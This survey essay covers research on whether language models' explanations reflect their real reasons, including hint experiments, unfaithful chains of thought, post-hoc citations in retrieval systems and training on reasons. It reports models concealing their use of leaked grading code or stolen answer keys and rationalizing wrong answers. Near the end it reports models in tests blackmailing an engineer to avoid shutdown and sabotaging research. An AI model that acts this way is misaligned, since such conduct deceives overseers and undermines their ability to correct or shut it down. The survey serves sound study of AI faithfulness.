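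A model can also get most of the improvement in the loss by learning how common each label is. If it treats the two labels as equally likely, its average explanation loss is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If it learns only that "fairness" follows nine refusals in ten, the loss drops to 0.33.

The assistant could even match the annotators' labels 100 percent of the time without ever giving the actual cause of its decisions. Suppose the 40 files marked "no receipt" are exactly those without one. The assistant can learn to choose its label by checking for a receipt, while still deciding every claim by its amount. Its explanations would then vary sensibly from case to case, and a manager might find them well informed. But if a customer with a 240-dollar claim sent in the missing receipt, the assistant would refuse again because of the amount and change its stated reason to "fairness".

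### The first systems trained to explain themselves

Some early researchers openly set out to produce rationalizations. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) worked with a program that played *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, and used the recordings to write rules that generated similar sentences. They then trained a separate network to translate the game state and the program's latest move into such a sentence. They state that these explanations need not reflect how the program decided.

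Fifty-three people watched three robots that moved identically. One gave humanlike reasons, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. The robot that gave reasons received the most first-place rankings for satisfaction, and one participant said it felt like a friend. Its explanations may have been quite accurate about the human players, since Ericsson and Simon trusted reports made by thinking aloud. But the program had learned the game by a different method, so the players' reasons weren't necessarily the reasons for its moves.

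In a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 explanations by pausing the game after each move. They trained one narrator on only the squares near the frog, which were all their game-playing program needed, and another on the whole board. When they asked which style gave more confidence in the player, 48 people chose the whole-board narrator and 15 chose the other. If the whole-board narrator were attached to a program with the narrower view, it could cite logs and trucks that had no influence on the move. The study didn't test this directly, because the moves it showed came from human players.

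Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *TED*, compared their method to training a loan officer. A supervisor shows a new employee some applications, says whether to approve each one, and gives a reason such as "insufficient salary". Their method trains a model on cases, decisions and explanations, and the model predicts the decision and explanation together as one category. The model gave the expected explanation for 96.3 percent of tic-tac-toe moves and 99.4 percent of loans.

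Those scores came from unusually favourable data. The researchers generated the explanations from the same simple rules as the decisions, and changed any loan outcome that disagreed with the rules. They acknowledged that this might have inflated the loan figures. Real annotators don't usually label decisions by the rule that produced them. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to predicting the smell of chemicals and diagnosing skin cancer.

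*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) made a clear early distinction between real reasons and rationalizations. It called an explanation "introspective" if it was based on the driving system's internal state, and a "rationalization" if it merely justified what the system had done. The training explanations came from people who watched dashcam videos of other people's driving and imagined themselves as driving instructors. The paper calls these explanations rationalizations too, and notes that no person can report what the system itself was "thinking".

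The researchers tied the explanations to the driving system through its attention map, which shows how much weight the system gives each part of the image. They built two introspective narrators. One used the driving system's map, while the other had its own map but was penalized when the two maps differed. A third, rationalizing narrator was given the car's actions but could use any part of the image. In one clip, the driving system's attention was on a vehicle ahead. The introspective narrators' explanations cited the slow-moving car in front, but the rationalizing narrator missed that car and gave the explanation "because it's turning to the right".

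Human judges rated the two kinds of explanation about equally. They marked 64.0 percent of the rationalizations correct, compared with 62.4 and 66.0 percent for the two introspective versions. The paper notes that attending to part of an image doesn't guarantee that it affected the driving, which makes the comparison slightly less clear, but the judges were rating only whether an explanation was plausible.

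### Testing for a link

A few years into this work, researchers began checking whether a model's answers and explanations were related. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, pointed out that a large model might learn to answer and explain well without sharing any information between the two tasks. They tested versions of T5, the model Narang and colleagues had used, and found encouraging signs that its answers and explanations were related.

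In one test, researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's internal representation of the question. The answers and the explanations both held up at low levels of noise and broke down at about the same point. In the other test, they found the words in a question that mattered most to the answer, then retrained and tested the model with those words hidden. This damaged the explanations more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most to the explanation likewise damaged the answers.

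Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these results as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test is weaker, since an unreadable question would ruin both the answer and the explanation even if the model produced them entirely separately. The word test shows that answers and explanations depend on some of the same evidence, but this would also happen if an accurate model used the relevant words to answer and had separately learned that annotators tend to cite them.

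Much of the later work instead used explanations to make small models more accurate. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) trains a small model on answers and explanations from a much larger one, using a separate loss for each, and reports that the small model can outperform larger ones with less training data. *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models* (2023) applies a similar two-part loss to detecting abusive text. Training on explanations can therefore be useful even when nobody has checked whether the small model's explanations describe how it reaches its own answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* observes that existing training methods still often fit decisions and explanations to outside reference labels, rather than making a model's explanations consistent with its own behaviour. Some recent work tries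 to correct this, including *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), which trains models on explanations selected to be more faithful than the models' original ones.

### What makes label-fitting more or less likely

Label-fitting is easier when annotators write their labels after the act, because they can choose a reason that suits the outcome. They may also confabulate when explaining their own decisions. Broad labels make label-fitting easier too. Some of the workers who wrote explanations for Camburu and colleagues used the template "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]," which fits any unrelated pair. The researchers had to replace 11 percent of the explanations for following templates like this.

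More specific explanations are harder to produce by shortcut. Camburu and colleagues trained networks that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and these got 66 of 100 answers right but only about 7 of 100 explanations. "Fairness" is much closer to the template than to a specific explanation, because it could accompany almost any refusal.

Graders who see only the finished answer and its explanation can't penalize a false reason that sounds right. If developers also reward a model for giving the approved reason, for example by scoring whether it cites the expected part of its constitution, the model can earn the reward by learning what graders expect.

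A real link between decision and explanation is more likely when the model uses the same features for both, as in the driving system with a single attention map, or when the true cause is the easiest way to predict the label. If the shop's annotators had written "over the limit" on every claim above 200 dollars, the assistant could have predicted their label from the amount, which it already used to decide. Its explanations would then have been both expected and true. Hind and colleagues' rule-based data had this advantage.

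Training a model to give its reason before it acts can also help. Camburu and colleagues built a second system in which one network wrote an explanation and another chose the answer from that explanation alone. About 50 percent of its explanations were correct, up from 35 percent in the original system, and a version with an attention mechanism reached 64 percent. Accuracy on the answers fell from about 84 to 82 percent. Part of the improvement may have come from the researchers choosing the original network for its answers and the new ones for their explanations.

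In this design the explanation determines the answer, but it may not reveal why the first network chose that answer. The human explanations were so closely tied to the answers that a network could recover the answer from the explanation alone 97 percent of the time. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a network that writes the explanation first must already have implicitly chosen an answer. It could use some shortcut to choose the answer, then write an explanation that fits the answer and so conveys it to the second network.

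Many current methods train a single model to give the reason before the action. The loss in *BRIDGE* (2025) has the form −log p(*r* | *x*) − β log p(*a* | *x*, *r*), so the model predicts the action from both the case and the reason. Because the model still has the case as input, it can learn to ignore the reason. *SCOTT* (2023) addresses this by also training the model to give a wrong answer when the reasoning leads to one. The same question then has different target answers depending on the reasoning, so the model can't rely on the question alone. This encourages causal faithfulness, but not explanatory faithfulness.

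### A facial cue that stays in the explanation

*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether removing a cue from a model also removes it from the model's explanation. The system classifies emotions from photographs of faces. It first estimates the activity of a set of facial movements, such as raised cheeks or lip corners pulled up, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One component uses these numbers to predict the emotion. A small language model, the verbalizer, receives the same numbers and writes a sentence naming the movements and the emotion.

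The photograph affects the prediction only through the numbers, so the researchers could run a counterfactual test on them. They set one movement's number to zero, left the others unchanged, and checked whether the verbalizer still named that movement. A verbalizer trained in the ordinary way to name the active movements omitted the zeroed movement only 6 percent of the time. According to the paper, it had learned which movements tend to occur together and which usually accompany each emotion, so it largely ignored the numbers. For a happy face, it would name the movements that people associate with happiness.

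The researchers then built a constraint into the verbalizer. When a movement's number falls below one half, the system lowers the probability of naming that movement, and lowers it further as the number approaches zero. With this change, removing a movement that mattered to the emotion removed it from the explanation 62 percent of the time. When the researchers instead removed a movement that should have been irrelevant, the explanation kept the relevant ones 64 percent of the time. One reason the first figure isn't higher is that the verbalizer can't drop a movement it hadn't named.

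Because of the constraint, the verbalizer rarely names an inactive movement, but the movements it names may not all have affected the prediction. One explanation the paper presents as typical lists a dropped jaw, pulled-up lip corners and pressed lips as characteristic of happiness. The standard pattern the paper gives for happiness is raised cheeks and pulled-up lip corners, so only one of the three listed movements belongs to it.

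Huynh and colleagues also trained the emotion predictor to rely on the right movements. They tested this on videos of people with shoulder pain, where a standard pain score is a fixed combination of six movements, so the correct causes are known. Ordinary training produced a good pain detector, but the movements it relied on had an overlap of only 0.08 with those six, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then penalized the model when removing a relevant movement failed to change its prediction, or when removing an irrelevant one changed it. The overlap rose to 0.57, while detection fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

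That method needs a correct list of causes. When the researchers scrambled the list for a set of emotions, the model learned to follow the scrambled version. The verbalizer also had only 0.8 billion parameters and wrote to a template, so the 6 percent figure may not carry over to large models that explain themselves freely. An unmodified language model that read the movements as a text list, with no special training for faithfulness, did about as well on a related test. It changed its prediction appropriately 57 percent of the time when the researchers deleted a relevant movement from the list, and kept it 72 percent of the time when they deleted an irrelevant one. Ordinary models can evidently respond to evidence given to them as text. The trained verbalizer's failure shows that training put little pressure on it to use the numbers when habit was enough to produce the expected words.

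### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

Developers often have many questions with good answers but no record of the reasoning that connects them. They can show a model both the question and the answer, have it write the reasoning, and then train a second model on the result. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied how this affects the reasoning and the models trained on it. The first model draws its reasoning from *P*(reasoning | question, answer), but the second will have to draw its own from *P*(reasoning | question). The second model may therefore learn to reason as though it already knew the answer.

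The researchers measured the answer's influence on the reasoning in three ways. The simplest is how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in it. Another is how much easier the answer is to predict for a model that has read the reasoning. The third measure compares the model's uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view:

average of [H(next word | question, text so far) − H(next word | question, answer, text so far)]

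H again measures uncertainty. If giving the model the answer greatly reduces its uncertainty about each word, the answer is influencing the text, even if the text contains none of the answer's words.

To reduce the answer's influence, the researchers told the writer not to reveal the answer until the end, and also tried a more threatening version of that instruction. In another approach, the writer first outlined abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5", and then wrote the full reasoning from the outline. Higher scores in the table mean more influence from the answer.

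| Instruction to the writer | Answer's words in the reasoning | Answer's influence on each next word | Answer predictable from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Don't reveal it, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model that wrote the reasoning to hide the answer slightly reduced the visible overlap with the answer but increased the answer's influence on word choice. Peng and colleagues compare this to asking someone not to think of a white bear, because a model that has to avoid the answer must keep checking for it. Their measurements fit that explanation, but they didn't look inside the model for this checking. A reader who looked only for traces of the answer would have judged the reasoning slightly better,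 even though the answer had influenced it more.

Training on backward-written reasoning made a model much worse at mathematics. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 percent on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, before training, and 33.3 percent after training on reasoning from the plain instruction. With the instruction to hide the answer, it scored only 35.0 percent, and with the outline method, 40.0 percent. It reached 44.2 percent with a refined outline method, in which the researchers first trained the writer to produce good outlines. The refined method also gave the best results on four tests closer to the training material, including a test of instruction following.

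Peng and colleagues attribute the drop partly to training data that contained little competition-level mathematics, so it is hard to say how much of it came from rationalization. The gap of about 11 points between the plain instruction and the refined outline method is better evidence that the way the reasoning was produced matters, because the student models learned from the same questions and answers. Even the best method left the model 26 points below its starting score.

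The mathematics test also didn't compare these students with one trained on ordinary forward reasoning. The paper does make that comparison on a test of open-ended questions, where many different responses can earn a good score. There, the student trained on forward reasoning scored only slightly higher (45.2) than the one trained on plain backward reasoning (44.0). The student trained with the refined outline method scored 55.1, even though the writer of its reasoning could see the answer, so reasoning written with the answer in view isn't always poor training material.

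## Do language models cite reasons that did not drive their answers?

Language models sometimes cite reasons that had no part in producing their answers. Published rates range from 0.04 percent to 75 percent, partly because some models disclose what influenced them far more often than others, and partly because the experiments count different things. Most of the experiments use a method from psychology, in which researchers influence an answer and then check whether the explanation mentions the influence.

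### Planted influences

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions that followed a few solved examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the answer was always "(A)". This made the models more likely to choose (A) on the new question, but their chains of thought didn't mention the pattern, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned where the stockings lay. When the bias favoured a wrong option, the models often wrote reasoning to support it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of 13 tasks. On a test of social bias, the models gave stereotyped answers and justified them on other grounds.

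Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's chain of thought had contributed to its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they cut off the reasoning after each sentence and checked what the model would answer at that point. If the answer had stopped changing early on, the remaining reasoning was probably post hoc.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended Turpin's method to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and selected the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's guess, and others were improper, such as a leaked piece of grading code. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.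 The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The rate depended little on the size of the model but heavily on the kind of hint.

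| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged when followed (percent) |
|---|---|
| It had picked this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 |

These models were most open about the stolen answer, even though that help was improper, and least open about agreeing with themselves or an expert. A stolen answer key may be harder to leave unmentioned.

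DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of the hints it followed, almost twice the earlier figure. Young thinks the difference may come from more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and changes to the model. The standard matters a lot, since a second procedure, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three judge models, put the overall rate at 82.6 percent instead of 69.7.

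These figures describe the models' reasoning, which users often don't read. A cruder keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Some of that gap may arise because short replies have less room to mention anything and because a keyword can appear in reasoning that rejects the hint. Still, someone who read only the replies would usually not learn what had changed the answer.

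### Hints and newer models

Anthropic reported that some later Claude models rarely followed such hints, which would make the test useless. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested thirty models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones, especially when the hint was wrong, but much more often than Anthropic's reports had suggested.

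All thirty models were also more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the design. The researchers counted a correct hint only when the model had got the question wrong without it, but a model sometimes finds the right answer on a second try without using the hint, so it has nothing to acknowledge. When Redwood dropped every question that a model ever got right unaided, the median gap shrank to 19 points but remained for all thirty. Young describes an earlier test by other researchers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

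This pattern makes false explanations harder to catch. When a hint is correct, sound reasoning also supports the option it points to, so the model can leave out the hint and write a good argument in which a reader will find no errors.

Redwood couldn't reproduce the original DeepSeek-R1 results. The model followed wrong hints far less often than Chen's team had reported, for reasons Redwood couldn't identify, and when it did follow them, it seemed to disclose this much more often. The choice of judge model may explain the higher disclosure rate. Claude 3 Opus, a model from the period of the original study, gave a figure close to the published one, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts as much more faithful. Nobody has a set of correct verdicts to check the judges against. Many of the newest models also reveal only a summary of their reasoning, which could omit a hint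 that the full reasoning mentioned. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The GPT-5.6 models are still worrying, because they followed wrong hints more often than most models did and rarely mentioned them.

### The same answer to opposite questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for false explanations without planting hints. They used factual questions that compare two things, and asked each question in both orders. One question was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. In one response, it reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of a place in the southern hemisphere.

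By that reasoning, the model should answer yes to the reverse question, whether the salt flat is south of the river. But it answered no 126 times out of 200. In one of these responses, it argued that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense. Either explanation might seem plausible on its own, but the model can't have applied the same rule to both questions. The questions differed only in the order of the names, which neither explanation mentions.

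The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question from 15 leading models of the time. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other. The model also had to favor yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, such as those about which of two books is shorter, and its wrong answers on the pair had to match that preference.

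OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, with 13.49 percent of pairs unfaithful. The rate was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it was allowed a short chain of thought. These rates count only systematic failures under strict conditions, so they can't be compared with the rates from the hint experiments, which count only answers that a hint had changed.

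More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly when its limit on thinking was raised from a small amount to the maximum. With the small limit, it sometimes declined to answer because it lacked information. It declined much less often with the maximum, and on some of these questions it instead wrote a longer chain of thought and made up reasons for a yes or a no. Training on human feedback can't be the only cause of the problem, because a Llama model that had only been pretrained had a rate of 3.25 percent, compared with 2.09 percent for a related model that had gone through later training.

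Some of these results could arise without rationalization. Changing the wording of a question may change which facts a model recalls, and the model may then reason faithfully from a wrong fact. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film, with no change of argument. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model picks facts to suit its answer, because the fact is often right in one version and wrong in the other, but recall that depends on wording could produce the same pattern. The roughly 18 percent of unfaithful pairs in which the facts stayed the same and the argument changed are better evidence of rationalization. Measurements inside the models also suggest that the lean toward yes or no was partly present before the reasoning began, though the researchers say they haven't established which caused which.

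They found another kind of false account in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate mathematics competition. One problem is to find the whole numbers *n* for which a certain equation has solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one example with *n* = 2, which failed, and concluded "after careful examination of the constraints" that there were no solutions for any *n* above 1. The conclusion was correct, but the model's working contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the same model that step in a separate conversation, it judged the step invalid.

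### Remembering a reason and rereading it

People sometimes explain choices they never made, as in the experiments where Johansson and colleagues handed participants the photograph they had not chosen. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test on the kind of people who supply training data for language models. Fifty online annotators each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better response in each. Four times, Wu then showed each annotator the response they had rejected, under a heading stating that they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice.

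The annotators missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One annotator had preferred an answer explaining that people call Lucifer the "morning star" because of the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer in its place, which describes Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and sun. The annotator praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

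The 91 percent figure probably overstates how many swaps went unnoticed. A swap counted as noticed only if the annotator wrote explicitly that the response wasn't the one they had chosen, and complaints about its quality didn't count. About 40 percent of the annotators showed some awareness of the trick. Nine of them described it in a questionnaire afterwards, although they hadn't objected to any swap. Many of the choices must also have been close, since the annotators agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1 percent of the time, not far above chance. Even so, people who write explanations for training data can evidently give a reason that had nothing to do with their choice.

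Wu then tested 15 language models. Each chose between two responses and explained its choice. The experimenter thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1 to 33 percent. Most of the models therefore seemed much better than people at identifying what they had chosen.

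But the models' earlier answers and reasons were still in the conversation. Wu repeated the test with the reasons removed, so that each model's first reply gave only the letter of the response it preferred. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false account rose from 1.5 percent of trials to 51.7 percent. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one. Six models still caught nearly every false account.

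DeepSeek-R1 did badly once its written argument was removed, apparently because it had been comparing the experimenter's remark with that argument. The six models that still did well didn't need to remember their reasons either, because the letter they had chosen was in the text. Wu suggests that these models may have reread the two responses.

A model that repeats its reason when asked again may therefore just be copying its earlier reply. If the refund assistant wrote "fairness" in its first reply, it can cite fairness in later replies even if fairness never affected its decision. Such consistency is weak evidence that a reason is true.

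Some of the models that accepted the false account may also have been deferring to the user. In another version, the experimenter correctly stated which response the model had chosen, called the other one much better, and suggested reconsidering. The typical model then abandoned its choice about 91 percent of the time.

The last part of Wu's study estimated how much damage unreliable preferences could do in training. Developers use people's choices to train a reward model, a program that scores replies during later training. Wu swapped some labels in a public set of about 160,000 comparisons. For a small reward model, swapping about 16 percent halved the average gap in score between better and worse replies. For a larger one, it took about 33 percent. The damage barely showed in the usual accuracy check, which fell by only 0.9 points when a tenth of the labels were wrong. However, the human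 experiment doesn't show that real labels are wrong at anything like these rates. Annotation platforms record a choice before asking for the reason, and they don't normally swap the responses.

### A choice that never existed

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) asked models to report a choice they had never made, whereas Wu's models had made one. The experimenter showed Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 ten numbered options, told each model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which one it had chosen.

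The argument that no choice existed rests on the fact that a model's internal state depends entirely on its weights and the text it has processed so far. Every run of the game had exactly the same text up to "DONE", so every run was in the same state at that point. Yet the later answers were spread over all ten options. If the model names option 7 in one run and option 3 in another, the difference must have come from the random sampling of words when it answered the final question, not from a secret choice made earlier.

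Shkolnikov compared this with runs in which the instructions stated that the model's secret choice was option 8. When the experimenter asked, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 percent. In a related check, they recovered the assigned choice in all 160 cases, so they could keep track of a secret choice when they were given one.

In further runs, Shkolnikov let the random draw pick an option, added it to the conversation, and asked for an explanation. The models justified whichever option had come up, such as 7. Their explanations can't have been the reasons for the choice, since only chance had separated 7 from the other options. When the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason, the models reported that reason correctly.

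The experiment shows only that a model's later report of a choice doesn't prove it made that choice earlier. The model may still have a real leaning toward certain numbers throughout, even if it hasn't chosen one. A model that first wrote "I'll take 7" in a private chain of thought would also have had a choice to report. Shkolnikov likewise argues that an explanation written after a choice has entered the conversation may be a confabulation built around that choice.

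If a customer asks the refund assistant why it refused a claim, the assistant works out its reason only after reading the question. If the amount led to the refusal, the assistant may draw on the amount again and give the true reason, but it could cite "fairness" instead.

### Sources that agree with the answer

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before answering and cite the ones that support each statement, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) shows why a statement may not have come from the document cited for it, although readers naturally assume it did.

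Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and one of the documents it has been given says that it is Berlin. The model could read this and repeat it, or it could recall the answer from its training, then look for a document that mentions Berlin and cite it. The reply and the citation are identical in both cases, and the citation is correct because the document supports the statement. But in the second case the model would have given the same answer without the document. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the document supports the claim and also helped cause the model to make it.

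Researchers tested Command-R+, a model built to answer questions from documents, by planting words from its answers in unrelated documents. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered Carl Weathers and cited two suitable documents. The researchers then added only the name "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and now cited the Nixon passage as well.

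The model did this in 12 percent of trials when the altered document came from an unrelated search, and in 57 percent when the model had judged the document relevant to the question but hadn't cited it. The 57 percent is 273 of 476 trials with planted words, though the paper's abstract presents it as a share of citations. It leaves out trials in which the model no longer gave the original statement, and it doesn't measure how often citations are unfaithful in normal use.

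Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without planted words. The model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still available.

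| Where the researchers planted the words | Wallat and colleagues: planted document cited (percent) | Khan and Bhuyan: planted document cited, less control (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Document from an unrelated question | 12 | 2 to 11 |
| Relevant document the model hadn't cited | 57 | 3 to 15 |
| Document cited for a different statement | 55 | 11 to 20 |

The ranges cover four sets of questions. The lower figures may partly reflect a stricter citation format. Command-R+ could cite several documents for one statement, so it could add the planted one and keep the others. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so their model could cite a bad source only by leaving out a good one.

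The control mattered most for documents that the model already cited for something else. The model cited these documents in every trial without planted words. If a researcher counts any citation as a sign that the planted words worked, they seem to work in 79 to 90 percent of trials, but that figure reflects only how the researchers chose the documents.

Khan and Bhuyan's test shows that a citation can come from shallow matching, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations do. It therefore doesn't support their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. When the citation moves to the cartoon, it clearly depends on the wording. But the model may still have got its original answer from the Heath Ledger article, in which case the original citation was faithful.

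van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, reached a compatible result by looking inside a small Llama model, where the decision to cite relied heavily on matching names between the question and the document and was partly separate from producing the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of their model that other researchers had trained with rewards to search for information and answer correctly. These versions cited planted documents about as often as the original did, though one did slightly worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. The lack of improvement makes sense because the reward depended on the answer and did not penalize false citations.

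An unfaithful citation does little harm to a reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany, since the document confirms it. It matters more when a model cites a rule. Suppose the refund assistant refuses the 240-dollar claim and cites a clause in the shop's returns policy that excludes damage caused by the customer. The clause does apply to the coat, so a manager who checks it approves the refusal. But if the assistant is still acting on the 200-dollar limit, the manager will be wrong about how it will handle the next claim.

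### Stated values and the advice that follows

Models also state values without tying them to a particular action. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) examines whether models' advice matches the values they endorse. Its framework, VALDI, uses 4,941 situations in which someone asks for guidance on a personal or ethical dilemma. For each situation, a model first rates whether advice to the person should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. In a separate task, it writes the advice, then writes another version after four steps of explicit reasoning.

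Another language model labels which values the advice encourages or discourages. The researchers score how well these labels match the original ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and random labels would score about 0.3. The table shows results for 500 of the situations.

| Model | Advice written at once | Advice written after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
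| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

All four models did better than chance but fell far short of a perfect match, and reasoning made the match slightly worse in three of them. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement and power in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. It was more likely to keep security and concern for others. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", reasoning that looks principled but doesn't make the model's actions match its values. They suggest that later training may have taught models to express mainly the values people find acceptable.

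The gap is probably smaller than it looks from the scores. The scoring method gives equal weight to common and rare ratings, so a model that encourages benevolence in nearly every situation can lose many points over a few exceptions. On a simpler measure of distance, GPT-4o's advice differed from its ratings by about a third of a step per value, where one step separates "neutral" from "encourage". The judge model also agreed with human annotators less than they agreed with each other, so some of the mismatches are its errors.

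Even a large gap wouldn't by itself prove rationalization. A man who says he values exercise but skips the gym may be weak-willed, or he may have had something more important to do. He is rationalizing only if he gives a reason for skipping it, such as time with his family, that played no part in his decision. The VALDI models rated values in one task and gave advice in another, without stating that the advice followed from the ratings. A model could also rate security highly in general and reasonably leave it out of a reply about whether to forgive a friend.

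A close match wouldn't prove that the values had guided the advice, either, since the model could have picked value labels to fit the advice. A counterfactual test would have to change how much was at stake for one value in a situation and check whether the advice changed.

Rakshit and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a system that compares a model's output with a target list of values and has another model rewrite the output where the two differ. Rewriting the finished advice worked better than rewriting the reasoning that came before it. The listed values do influence the rewritten advice, because a different list would lead to different corrections. But this influence comes from the added system, and the model that wrote the first draft may be no more guided by the values than before.

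## Does teaching a model reasons make it act on them?

Developers often train a model on the reasons behind its rules, hoping it will behave well in situations that no rule or example covers. Three claims about this training are easy to confuse: that it changes how the model behaves, that the model can recite the reasons afterwards, and that a reason the model recites caused the action the model is explaining.

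Suppose the shop retrains its refund assistant on replies that explain why customers deserve equal treatment. The assistant might make better decisions overall and talk sensibly about fairness, but still refuse the 240-dollar claim because of the amount. Models easily learn to recite reasons. Several experiments have found that training on reasons also improves behaviour, sometimes by a lot, but very few test whether a recited reason caused a particular action.

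### Explaining good behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic reported that leading AI models sometimes behaved badly in invented workplace dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models. In tests where Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it did so in 22 percent of runs on average.

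The researchers first generated similar temptations and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude had resisted them. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. They then collected new transcripts after instructing the model, for example, to act openly and oppose deception. They deleted the instructions before training, so the model learned only from the replies. Claude resisted temptation in these transcripts too, but it more often discussed the ethics of its decision. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

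| Training data added | Approximate misconduct rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Claude resists temptation | 15 |
| Claude resists temptation and discusses the ethics more | 3 |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | 1 |
| Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas | 1 or less |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19 |

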